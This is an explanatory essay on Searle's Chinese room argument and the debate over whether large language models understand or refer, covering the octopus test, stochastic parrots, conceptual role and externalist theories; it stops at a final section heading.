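# The Chinese room argument and whether large language models understand language

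## What does the Chinese room argument claim, and does it apply to language models?

The Chinese room argument, in the philosophy of mind, holds that a computer could not understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980, and philosophers and computer scientists have been replying to it ever since. Searle based it on a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters and gives answers that Chinese speakers think come from a fluent speaker.

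Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the argument. Engineers train them first to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train them further in other ways. They converse well enough that the room no longer sounds far-fetched. People who argue about them tend to confuse three questions: whether a program can understand anything simply by running, whether a system can learn what words mean from text alone, and whether the words a model produces mean anything. Searle was asking the first question, about programs in general, so it made no difference to him where a program came from or whether it had learned from text.

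### The room and its target

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, criticized the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, any reader would say no, even though the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

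Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to the first, and then a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the English rules the program. Searle supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. He understands the English stories but none of the Chinese, even though he is doing everything a computer running the program does. He concludes that the computer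 doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, not even partially, as he understands German.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* boils the narrow version down to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
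3. So strong AI is false.

Premise 1 attributes understanding to a system, but premise 2 is about a man. Much of the debate since 1980 has been over whether the man's understanding is what matters.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) also gives a more general argument, whose premises don't mention the room. It relies on the difference between syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, and semantics, what the symbols mean. The premises are that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have semantic contents (a thought about an election is about the election), and that syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics. Searle concludes that no program is by itself sufficient for a mind. The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which he supports by extending the story. Suppose he decides to treat the symbols in the room as chess moves, while someone at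 the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the way he shuffles the symbols determines which reading is correct.

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, objects that the brain is a counterexample to Searle's premise. Neurons fire according to physical law, not meaning, so at that level the brain also follows rules, yet it has mental contents. Searle can accept this description. He grants that brains run any number of programs, and that machines can think, since brains are machines. But he claims that brains have mental contents because of their specific causal powers, which running a program does not reproduce, just as simulating a stomach does not digest pizza. This answer preserves the premise, but Searle concedes that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states, so he cannot identify the causal power that a computer lacks.

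Searle's account of what the argument showed also changed over time. The abstract of his 1980 paper states the conclusion in terms of intentionality, which is a mental state's being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. In 2010 he wrote that the argument had shown programs to be insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The 1980 paper had mentioned consciousness only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support adding it. The change matters for language models because, if understanding requires conscious experience, nobody can establish it from a model's output or behavior. If understanding requires only that the model's states be about the right things, it may be possible to investigate whether they are.

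### Three replies and their answers

Searle tried the argument out on AI researchers before he published it, and the most common response was the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and stored symbols, do the calculations in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

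This argument works only if a person must understand whatever anything inside him understands, and that is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland: parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, yet many good fielders could not solve one themselves. Searle also argued that the only reason to suppose a Chinese-understanding subsystem exists is that the answers come out right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that by that standard his stomach might qualify too, since it can be described as processing information. He is right that the systems reply gives no positive evidence of understanding, but his own argument was meant to show that the system doesn't understand, and the man's failure to understand Chinese is not enough to show that.

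According to the virtual mind reply, a close relative of the systems reply, strong AI doesn't have to claim that the man, or the man and rulebook together, understands Chinese. Running the program might create another agent that does, just as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. The philosopher David Cole illustrates this by extending the conversation. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's, nor will they draw on his memories or opinions. A single program might even reply in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. The reply fits language models fairly well, since one set of stored numbers can produce answers from any number of different characters.

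Searle's complaint about begging the question applies here too, because a character with a consistent life story is still only a pattern in the answers. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness, but premise 2 does not rule this out.

The robot reply accepts that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, but proposes putting it in a robot with cameras, wheels and arms and letting it learn as a child does. Searle noted that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also argued that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The man would match them to other symbols, some of which would happen to drive the robot's legs, and still not understand any of them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man sitting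 in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but that this does not show every link would be wrong.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes the difficulty in a way that is still relevant, even though the systems it addressed are no longer current. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find that each entry leads only to more characters. This is hard for a person who already has a language, though codebreakers have managed something like it by drawing on their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning a first language. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

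Harnad thought that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would not solve the problem, because most of what needs explaining is how a system picks out horses from among mules, donkeys and stones. He proposed that a system first learn, from its sensory input, to detect the features that reliably mark off a category, and attach elementary names to those detectors. It could then learn further words from descriptions, so that a system able to recognise horses and stripes could get "zebra" from a definition. He suggested neural networks for learning the detectors. He also held that such networks are not symbol systems in the strict sense, because their internal connections do not combine according to a formal syntax. This distinction does little to exempt language models from his argument, because a network that has received only text can still only relate words to other words, whatever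 its internal design.

### A language model in the room

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds in successive layers, using billions of stored numbers called weights. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on how likely that token is to come next. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the scores with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across a very large body of text. When people later use the model, the weights stay fixed. To write a reply, the program chooses one of the more likely tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*,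 describes the process, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete".

A person could do all of this with a pencil, using dice for the randomness. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by present standards, requires about 14 billion steps per token, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. At one step a second, without sleep, the person would need about 440 years to produce one token and about 44,000 years to produce a reply of a hundred tokens. Before starting the reply, the person would also have to do the same arithmetic for the whole question.

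More people would speed up the work, up to a point. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the story among the forerunners of Searle's room. If each student did one step a second and the work were divided perfectly, they would need nearly four months to produce a single token of the 7-billion-weight model's output.

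Searle addressed neural networks long before anyone built one as large as today's language models. He argued that one worker can do step by step any calculation that many units can do in parallel, so if the man in the room does not understand Chinese by virtue of the calculation, neither does the network. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each playing the part of a node. None of them knows Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn any. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls this extension of the argument fallacious. The step from each player to the whole gym does look weak, and the objection to it is the systems reply applied to a bigger system.

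Others think that learned weights change the case. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the writer Robert Wright declares the argument dead. He asks the reader to plot animals on a chart by deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might sit at (8,3) and a tiger at (10,10). A language model builds a map like this during training, without anyone writing it in by hand. The map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings lie close together on it. Searle's rulebook, as Wright reads it, has only rules for turning one squiggle into another, whereas the model uses something that works as a representation of meaning. A critic might object that the map relates words only to other words. Wright replies that newer models also take in images, and can name an apple when someone points a camera at it.

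Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes a more guarded case, which Kim says does not refute Searle. Kim thinks the room persuades people because they picture a rulebook that somebody else wrote in advance and an operator who cannot tell whether a question is about geography or feelings. In that rulebook, "mountain" and "river" are related only in the ways the rules state. Kim argues that learned systems differ from both parts of this picture. A small network trained on a kind of clock arithmetic arrived at a method that no designer had given it. When a researcher planted a concept in the internal activity of a large model, the model could sometimes report which concept it was, though even the most capable model did so only about 20% of the time.

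That restraint is justified, because Searle wrote that nothing in the argument depended on the details of Schank's programs, and that he could have any formal program he liked. A list of 7 billion weights, with instructions for multiplying them, is a formal program, so the man in the room could follow it too. He would have even less to go on than the man in Searle's original room, because he would see only numbers and never a Chinese character. He would compute the model's report on its own internal state the same way, without learning what it was about. Wright's animal chart doesn't help him either, because Wright added the axis labels "deadliness" and "speed", and the man gets only the coordinates. Pictures don't help because he receives them as numbers too.

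The argument's logic therefore applies equally to language models, as do the objections to it. Someone who accepted premise 2 for Schank's programs has no reason to reject it for language models just because their rules came from training. Critics who thought in 1980 that the man's failure to understand Chinese proved nothing about the whole system can still make that objection. One could also challenge the premise by denying that a person could run such a program at all. The amount of arithmetic involved gives this objection some force, but Searle only needed a person to be able to do so in principle.

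Readers share the intuition that there is no understanding in the room because they picture a man with a ledger and feel they can see everything that is going on. Chalmers remarked that a real room might take days, months or years over one exchange, and that intuitions tend to break down at such complexity. A language model with 7 billion parameters would take even longer to work through by hand. After sixty years without a break, the man would be about a seventh of the way to one token. His failure to notice any understanding of Chinese is about as informative as a single neuron's failure to notice it would be. This is most damaging to Searle's answer to the systems reply, which depends on whether someone who had memorised all 7 billion numbers and did the sums in his head would feel that he understood Chinese.

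Chalmers also gives a reason to think the Chinese room intuition fits older programs better than neural networks. In a program like Schank's, the symbol for elephants is an arbitrary label. Replacing it throughout with another label changes nothing, so the label seems to mean nothing to the machine. In a neural network, a pattern spread over many units represents elephants, and every part of the pattern affects how the network functions. Exchanging it with the pattern for dogs stops the system from working properly. This is some evidence that the network's states have an organisation of their own, which outsiders have not simply read into them. Whether such organisation could amount to meaning depends on whether a concept's place among other concepts is enough to give it content, which the thought experiment does not settle.

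Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so nothing a language model says can count for or against his argument. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, the observable side of language, has no way to learn meaning. This sounds much like Searle's conclusion, but they also predict that the system's behaviour will eventually reveal the problem, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate two people by eavesdropping on their messages, but sooner or later it gives itself away.

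## Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Whoever wrote the rulebook in Searle's room presumably knew Chinese, but a language model has no such author. Bender and Koller consider models trained only to predict text. They point out that neither the finished model nor the process that built it has access to anything but text, and they ask whether a system trained this way could ever learn what the text means.

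"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) bases its answer on a definition of meaning. Let E be the set of expressions in a language, and I the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker wants to convey or bring about by saying something. E × I is every possible pairing of an expression with an intent. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I that contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with wanting the window open, but not with wanting to know somebody's date of birth. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

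Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same in every situation where people use them. Bender and Koller write this as another relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of conventional meanings. A listener uses C to find the conventional meaning of the words, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess the intent. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning refers only to the emperor, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of what conventional meanings are, but they require these meanings to connect to something outside language, for example by giving a way to check whether a sentence is true.

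Both relations therefore connect language to something outside it, but a system learning from text alone has access only to the language. Bender and Koller conclude that text does not contain enough information to learn either relation.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and in time can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. O then cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

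O can manage small talk, because chat about the day is mostly social and O's replies only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but has noticed that they appear in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B tended to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" If O replies the same way, A may well accept the answer because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

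The story supports the claim that nobody can learn M from form alone, and also the claim that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". It is possible to accept one without the other. No test result alone could refute the claim about M, since a system might answer perfectly without connecting its words to anything, as Searle thought his room did. Failing the bear test wouldn't prove much about M either, because passing it also takes reasoning and creativity, as Bender and Koller acknowledge. Many fluent English speakers wouldn't know how to stop a bear with two sticks.

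They base the prediction on the fact that people keep thinking of new things to say. To keep up without learning meaning, they argue, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because memorising is not the only alternative to learning meaning. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums nobody has typed before without storing the answers in advance. A learner that found general patterns in text could also deal with new messages. The dispute is about whether those patterns would stop working at some point.

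In December 2019 Bender and Koller tested the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text-only model OpenAI had released that year. In their prompt, a man shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist starts to reply. One of GPT-2's five continuations was advice to punch the bear and run to the store. Another was advice to place the sticks over his head, which would supposedly stop his heart and take away his fear. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that this arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

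The arithmetic prediction failed within months. GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, could reliably add two-digit numbers after a few worked examples in its prompt. If it had only picked up a pattern in the digits, then the sum was never a test of meaning. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, typically to back away slowly, look as large as possible and keep the sticks for a last defence. That is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, since these chatbots have been trained on more than text. Their training text also includes many guides to surviving bears, whereas O had only two people's telegrams to learn from.

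### Code without a computer, photos without captions

Because the octopus has to think of good advice as well as learn a language, Bender and Koller add two narrower hypothetical tests. In the first, engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but give it no compiler and no examples of what any program does with a given input. They then show it a program and ask what it will output. In the second, they train a model on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing linking any photo to any text. They then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

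Bender and Koller call both of their tests, running Java code and answering questions about a picture, ridiculous and patently unfair. They argue that a system that knew what Java means could run it, and a system that knew English could answer the questions, so the tests must be unfair because of something the training left out. This is persuasive if the missing information can't be worked out from the training data, but the thought experiments assume that it can't. Later experiments have tried versions of both tests.

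Bender and Koller discuss a result that makes the photo test seem more feasible. In 2018, researchers built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Matching photos to English without captions is a similar problem, with pictures in place of the second language. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems ever translated as well as those trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That answer preserves their claim about M but makes the prediction about tests less convincing, because no text-only system can ever pass if a task stops counting as a test of meaning once such a system can do it.

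Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word for an object when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when somebody behind a screen said the word. Bender and Koller infer that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. The evidence suggests that young children need to interact with people, but television has pictures as well as words, so the Dutch example is weak evidence about whether text alone would be enough. The way children learn also does not settle how a machine could learn from text containing far more words than any child will ever hear.

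### What true statements can teach

Some code on GitHub comes with evidence of what it does in the form of unit tests, short checks that run a piece of code and specify the expected result. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but say that the system's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding.

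Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues turned this disagreement into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). A programmer who writes `assert 2+3 == 5` normally does so because it is true, so lines like this give clues about which expressions have the same value. To find out how much such clues could teach at best, Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context and always gets a correct answer, which is much more information than real text provides.

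For each expression e, the learner must produce a representation, μ(e). A separate procedure, δ, then receives two representations and a context κ, and has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there. It can't ask any questions of its own. If v(e, κ) is the value of e in context κ, the learner succeeds when

v(e, κ) = v(e′, κ) if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1

for every pair of expressions that can occur in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

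"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" proves that a system can learn which expressions have the same meaning by asking whether pairs of them are equal, provided each expression has the same value everywhere it can occur. Sums meet this condition. To represent 2+3, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals 2+3. It gets its first yes at "5" and records that string's place in the list. The same search for 1+4 also stops at "5", so the two representations match. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression it started with. The learner can then sort every sum correctly by value without having been told that 5 is the number of fingers on a hand.

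The method can break down when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues show this with small programs such as

```
def leq():
    return 10 < M
print(leq())
```

where M is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know, and might be infinite. Other programs in the language have a different number in place of 10. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. It can ask about 10, then 1,000, then a million, and get a yes each time. But it has to stop somewhere. If the largest number it tried was a million, M could be 1,000,001 or it could be infinite. All the answers so far would be the same in both cases, and so would the learner's representations, yet `1000001 < M` is false in one case and true in the other. Whichever it decides, it is wrong about one of the two languages, so no method can succeed for all of them.

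This proves impossibility, but it gives little support to the octopus argument. The problem comes from the unlimited range of possibilities for M and has little to do with the learner having only text. Someone who could run these programs and watch them print `True` or `False` would have the same problem, because each run checks only one number. The problem goes away if the numbers in the programs have an upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that the learner can then find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes, a standard that people don't meet in their own languages.

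They say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold there because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. They also consider text by many authors who disagree. If the learner is told only that somebody would treat two expressions as equal, even infinitely many answers may not determine how the expressions are related. Real text is more informative because it also shows how often people assert something. The formal work therefore supports Bender and Koller's claim that assertions don't always suffice for learning meaning, but it doesn't show how much meaning can be learned from them in English.

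### How current training goes beyond text

The models behind today's chatbots are not text-only models, and Bender and Koller limited their thesis to systems trained only to predict strings. They wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training added grounding data, to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. They suggested using photos, or records of conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful.

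Developers now use both kinds of data on a large scale. They train models on pictures together with text that describes them, a pairing that the photo test left out. They also use human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same request. Each choice carries some information about what the person asking wanted. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. For mathematics and programming, the model produces many attempts, a separate program runs the code or checks the answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In programming, this gives the model feedback from running code, which the Java test ruled out.

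These additions relate to different parts of Bender and Koller's definition. Captioned photos help with C, the conventional meaning of words, by linking "coconut" to what coconuts look like, but they reveal little about why anyone would mention a coconut. Human feedback is closer to M, the relation between words and a speaker's intent, though it is a noisy guide to intent because people also prefer answers that merely sound right. Searle would say that all of it reaches the machine as more symbols. But Bender and Koller care about whether the training data contains anything from outside language, which it now does.

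Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, had already made training central to the question, because it determines what information a model gets about the world. They concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, though it was by no means obvious that they could. Training has since changed enough to make the octopus a poor guide to today's chatbots. The argument from text-only training therefore can't show that these chatbots lack understanding, although the changes in training don't establish that they have it.

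### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper asks whether language models can be too big, and most of its answer concerns the resources that ever larger models use and the people they harm. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also warns that even a huge collection of web text doesn't represent humanity fairly. For example, OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

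Whether a model understands language matters because people trust fluent text. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation read well enough to hide the mistake. They explain that when we read something, we build up a partial picture of who wrote it, what they wanted to say and what they expect us to know already. We do this even with strangers' writing, and even when nobody wrote the text. A model's output therefore seems coherent because the reader interprets it in this way, as A did with O's reply about the catapult. They call a language model "a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to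 combine and without any reference to meaning.

Bender and colleagues are right that readers contribute a great deal to the meaning they find in a text, and this is a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding. It does not show that language models lack understanding, since readers also interpret a letter from a friend, who understands what it says. To support that claim, Bender and colleagues rely on the argument that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, and on experiments in which models lost their apparent skill once researchers removed accidental clues from the tests.

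The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Later the Computer History Museum in California held a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, and titled its report of the event *Parrots vs. Sparks*. The second half of the title refers to a 2023 paper in which Bubeck and others reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. By then many people were treating the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a hypothesis about what models could do, one that each new model might refute.

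Bender rejected that reading in a May 2026 blog post, writing that the phrase describes language models and is not a hypothesis about them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article (Bender, 2026), gives a similar description in plainer terms. It says that the system models how word forms are distributed in text, and that people use it to produce one likely next word after another. Oddly, the article offers this as part of an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason. Under that hypothesis, people mistake this process for reasoning.

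Critics answer that a description can also be inaccurate. "Produces likely next words" is hard to dispute as a rough account of text-only models, but the 2021 passage goes further. It denies that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, a claim that would be undermined if someone looked inside a language model and found one.

Salvaggio (2026), a writer and artist who respects "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", went through its passage on communicative intent sentence by sentence and had doubts about parts of it. Bender and colleagues say that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio thinks this is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people doing just that, but answers on their behalf that the data preserves the wording and not the intent behind it. Salvaggio has the most trouble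 with the claim that a model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because AI companies now use human feedback to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader. In a separate post, *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers the term "stochastic flocks" to the parrot image for systems in which several AI agents work together.

In her May post, Bender also concedes that models trained on images and text together have a very thin understanding. This fits the 2020 definitions, because a picture of a coconut is not language, and a system that can match the word to the picture has recovered a little of what the word is about. Her denial is strictest for text-only models, which hardly anyone now talks to.

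## Must words be tied to the world or to a speaker's intention to mean something?

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires both a speaker's intent and a link to something outside language. Other researchers have challenged both requirements. If they are right, a model's words could mean something even if the model has no intentions and has never encountered the things the words refer to.

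### Postage stamps and f = ma

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes too much about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Many meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", pick out nothing, and nobody can point to wit. Even for an ordinary object like a postage stamp, they argue, reference does not determine the concept. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We can recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them in advance, because a stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards became a way to pay, we knew at once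 that people could buy stamps with them.

A concept's place in a network like this is its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill take another example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is (something to do with the Higgs field), yet their thoughts about mass still have meaning.

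If meaning works like this, a system could learn much of it from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so Piantadosi and Hill treat text as a low-dimensional projection of human thought that keeps some of its structure. They cite a 1980 paper showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same is possible for language. They say only experiments can settle whether predicting text is enough to recover conceptual roles, and they think models' success on tasks involving related concepts already suggests that it is, at least in part.

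They also concede that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as one optional part of a conceptual role. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery added to a concept they already had. By the same reasoning, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut even if it lacks other parts, such as what one looks like.

The same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject, which is a difficulty for conceptual role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, show this with the word "and", which should be an easy case because it doesn't refer to anything. Suppose "and" gets its meaning from two rules: you can infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and you can infer either one from "A and B". An AND gate, a common component of electronic circuits, has the same structure. It outputs 1 only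 when both inputs are 1, and a 1 could stand for high voltage, a bright light or one state of anything else that has two. The rules give "and" its usual meaning only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false, and whether a model's sentences are statements is the point in dispute.

Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a whole language has far more structure than one gate, so it would fit far fewer subjects. This narrows the choice, but it doesn't explain why fitting a subject should mean being about it.

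### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look outside the model for what links its words to the world. They draw on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. It does so even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, because he got the name through a chain of people that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would refer to nobody, because no such chain would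 link them to Peano.

A language model trained on that sentence gets the name from the same source as Luke. Bender and Koller stress that a text-only model receives only form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms come with a history of people using them to refer to things. That history can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. They think whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, but don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

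They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a screen that shows only text. Most people would accept that Izzy's messages refer to things outside the chamber. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person with intentions, so the example doesn't help with the objection that models have no intentions.

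That objection has support from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be simple enough for a small child to have, and leave open whether a model could have it. But the aardvark's owner intends to use the name for something else, so the example shows that a contrary intention can break the chain, but not that the chain breaks when there is no intention either way.

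Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that words can have meaning without a mind behind each use of them. Speakers' intentions may have helped to establish a convention, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses the convention must have such intentions. Grindrod adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which producers of a name deal directly with the thing it names and can add to the information circulating about it, while consumers only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, mainly to settle which meaning they have in mind when the name has several. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that what comes later in a conversation might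 settle the meaning instead.

Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan, who holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. That usefulness helps explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to whatever leads people to choose one word over another, but it plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, which is a coincidence. Grindrod admits that a word like "that" is harder to account for, since philosophers who explain its meaning without speakers' intentions often rely on things like pointing, which a model can't do.

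Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are externalists too, but they no longer start from a theory of reference. In 2021 they had proposed that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received about it in training. Now they point out that we are surer that people can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it. They think the same is true of ChatGPT. It tells us that Paris is the capital of France, so they conclude that it can talk about Paris and that theorists should work out how. They give the octopus and the Chinese room almost no weight against billions of real conversations. However, those conversations are strong evidence only that the output seems meaningful, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept and explain differently.

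### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack those intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

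They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds could mean anything under some convention, so a speaker has to be using a particular convention. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada.

Speakers needn't think this through, because the intention can be implicit. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and if her animal concept leads her to speak, she intends the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has nothing comparable, because it represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that the model can't tell that its numbers stand for language, since engineers use the same kind of network for proteins and brain scans.

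Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, there is no fact about what its word "bat" means. On their account, the reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer and picks the interpretation that makes it relevant. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn true things from it.

### Does "bat" have only one vector?

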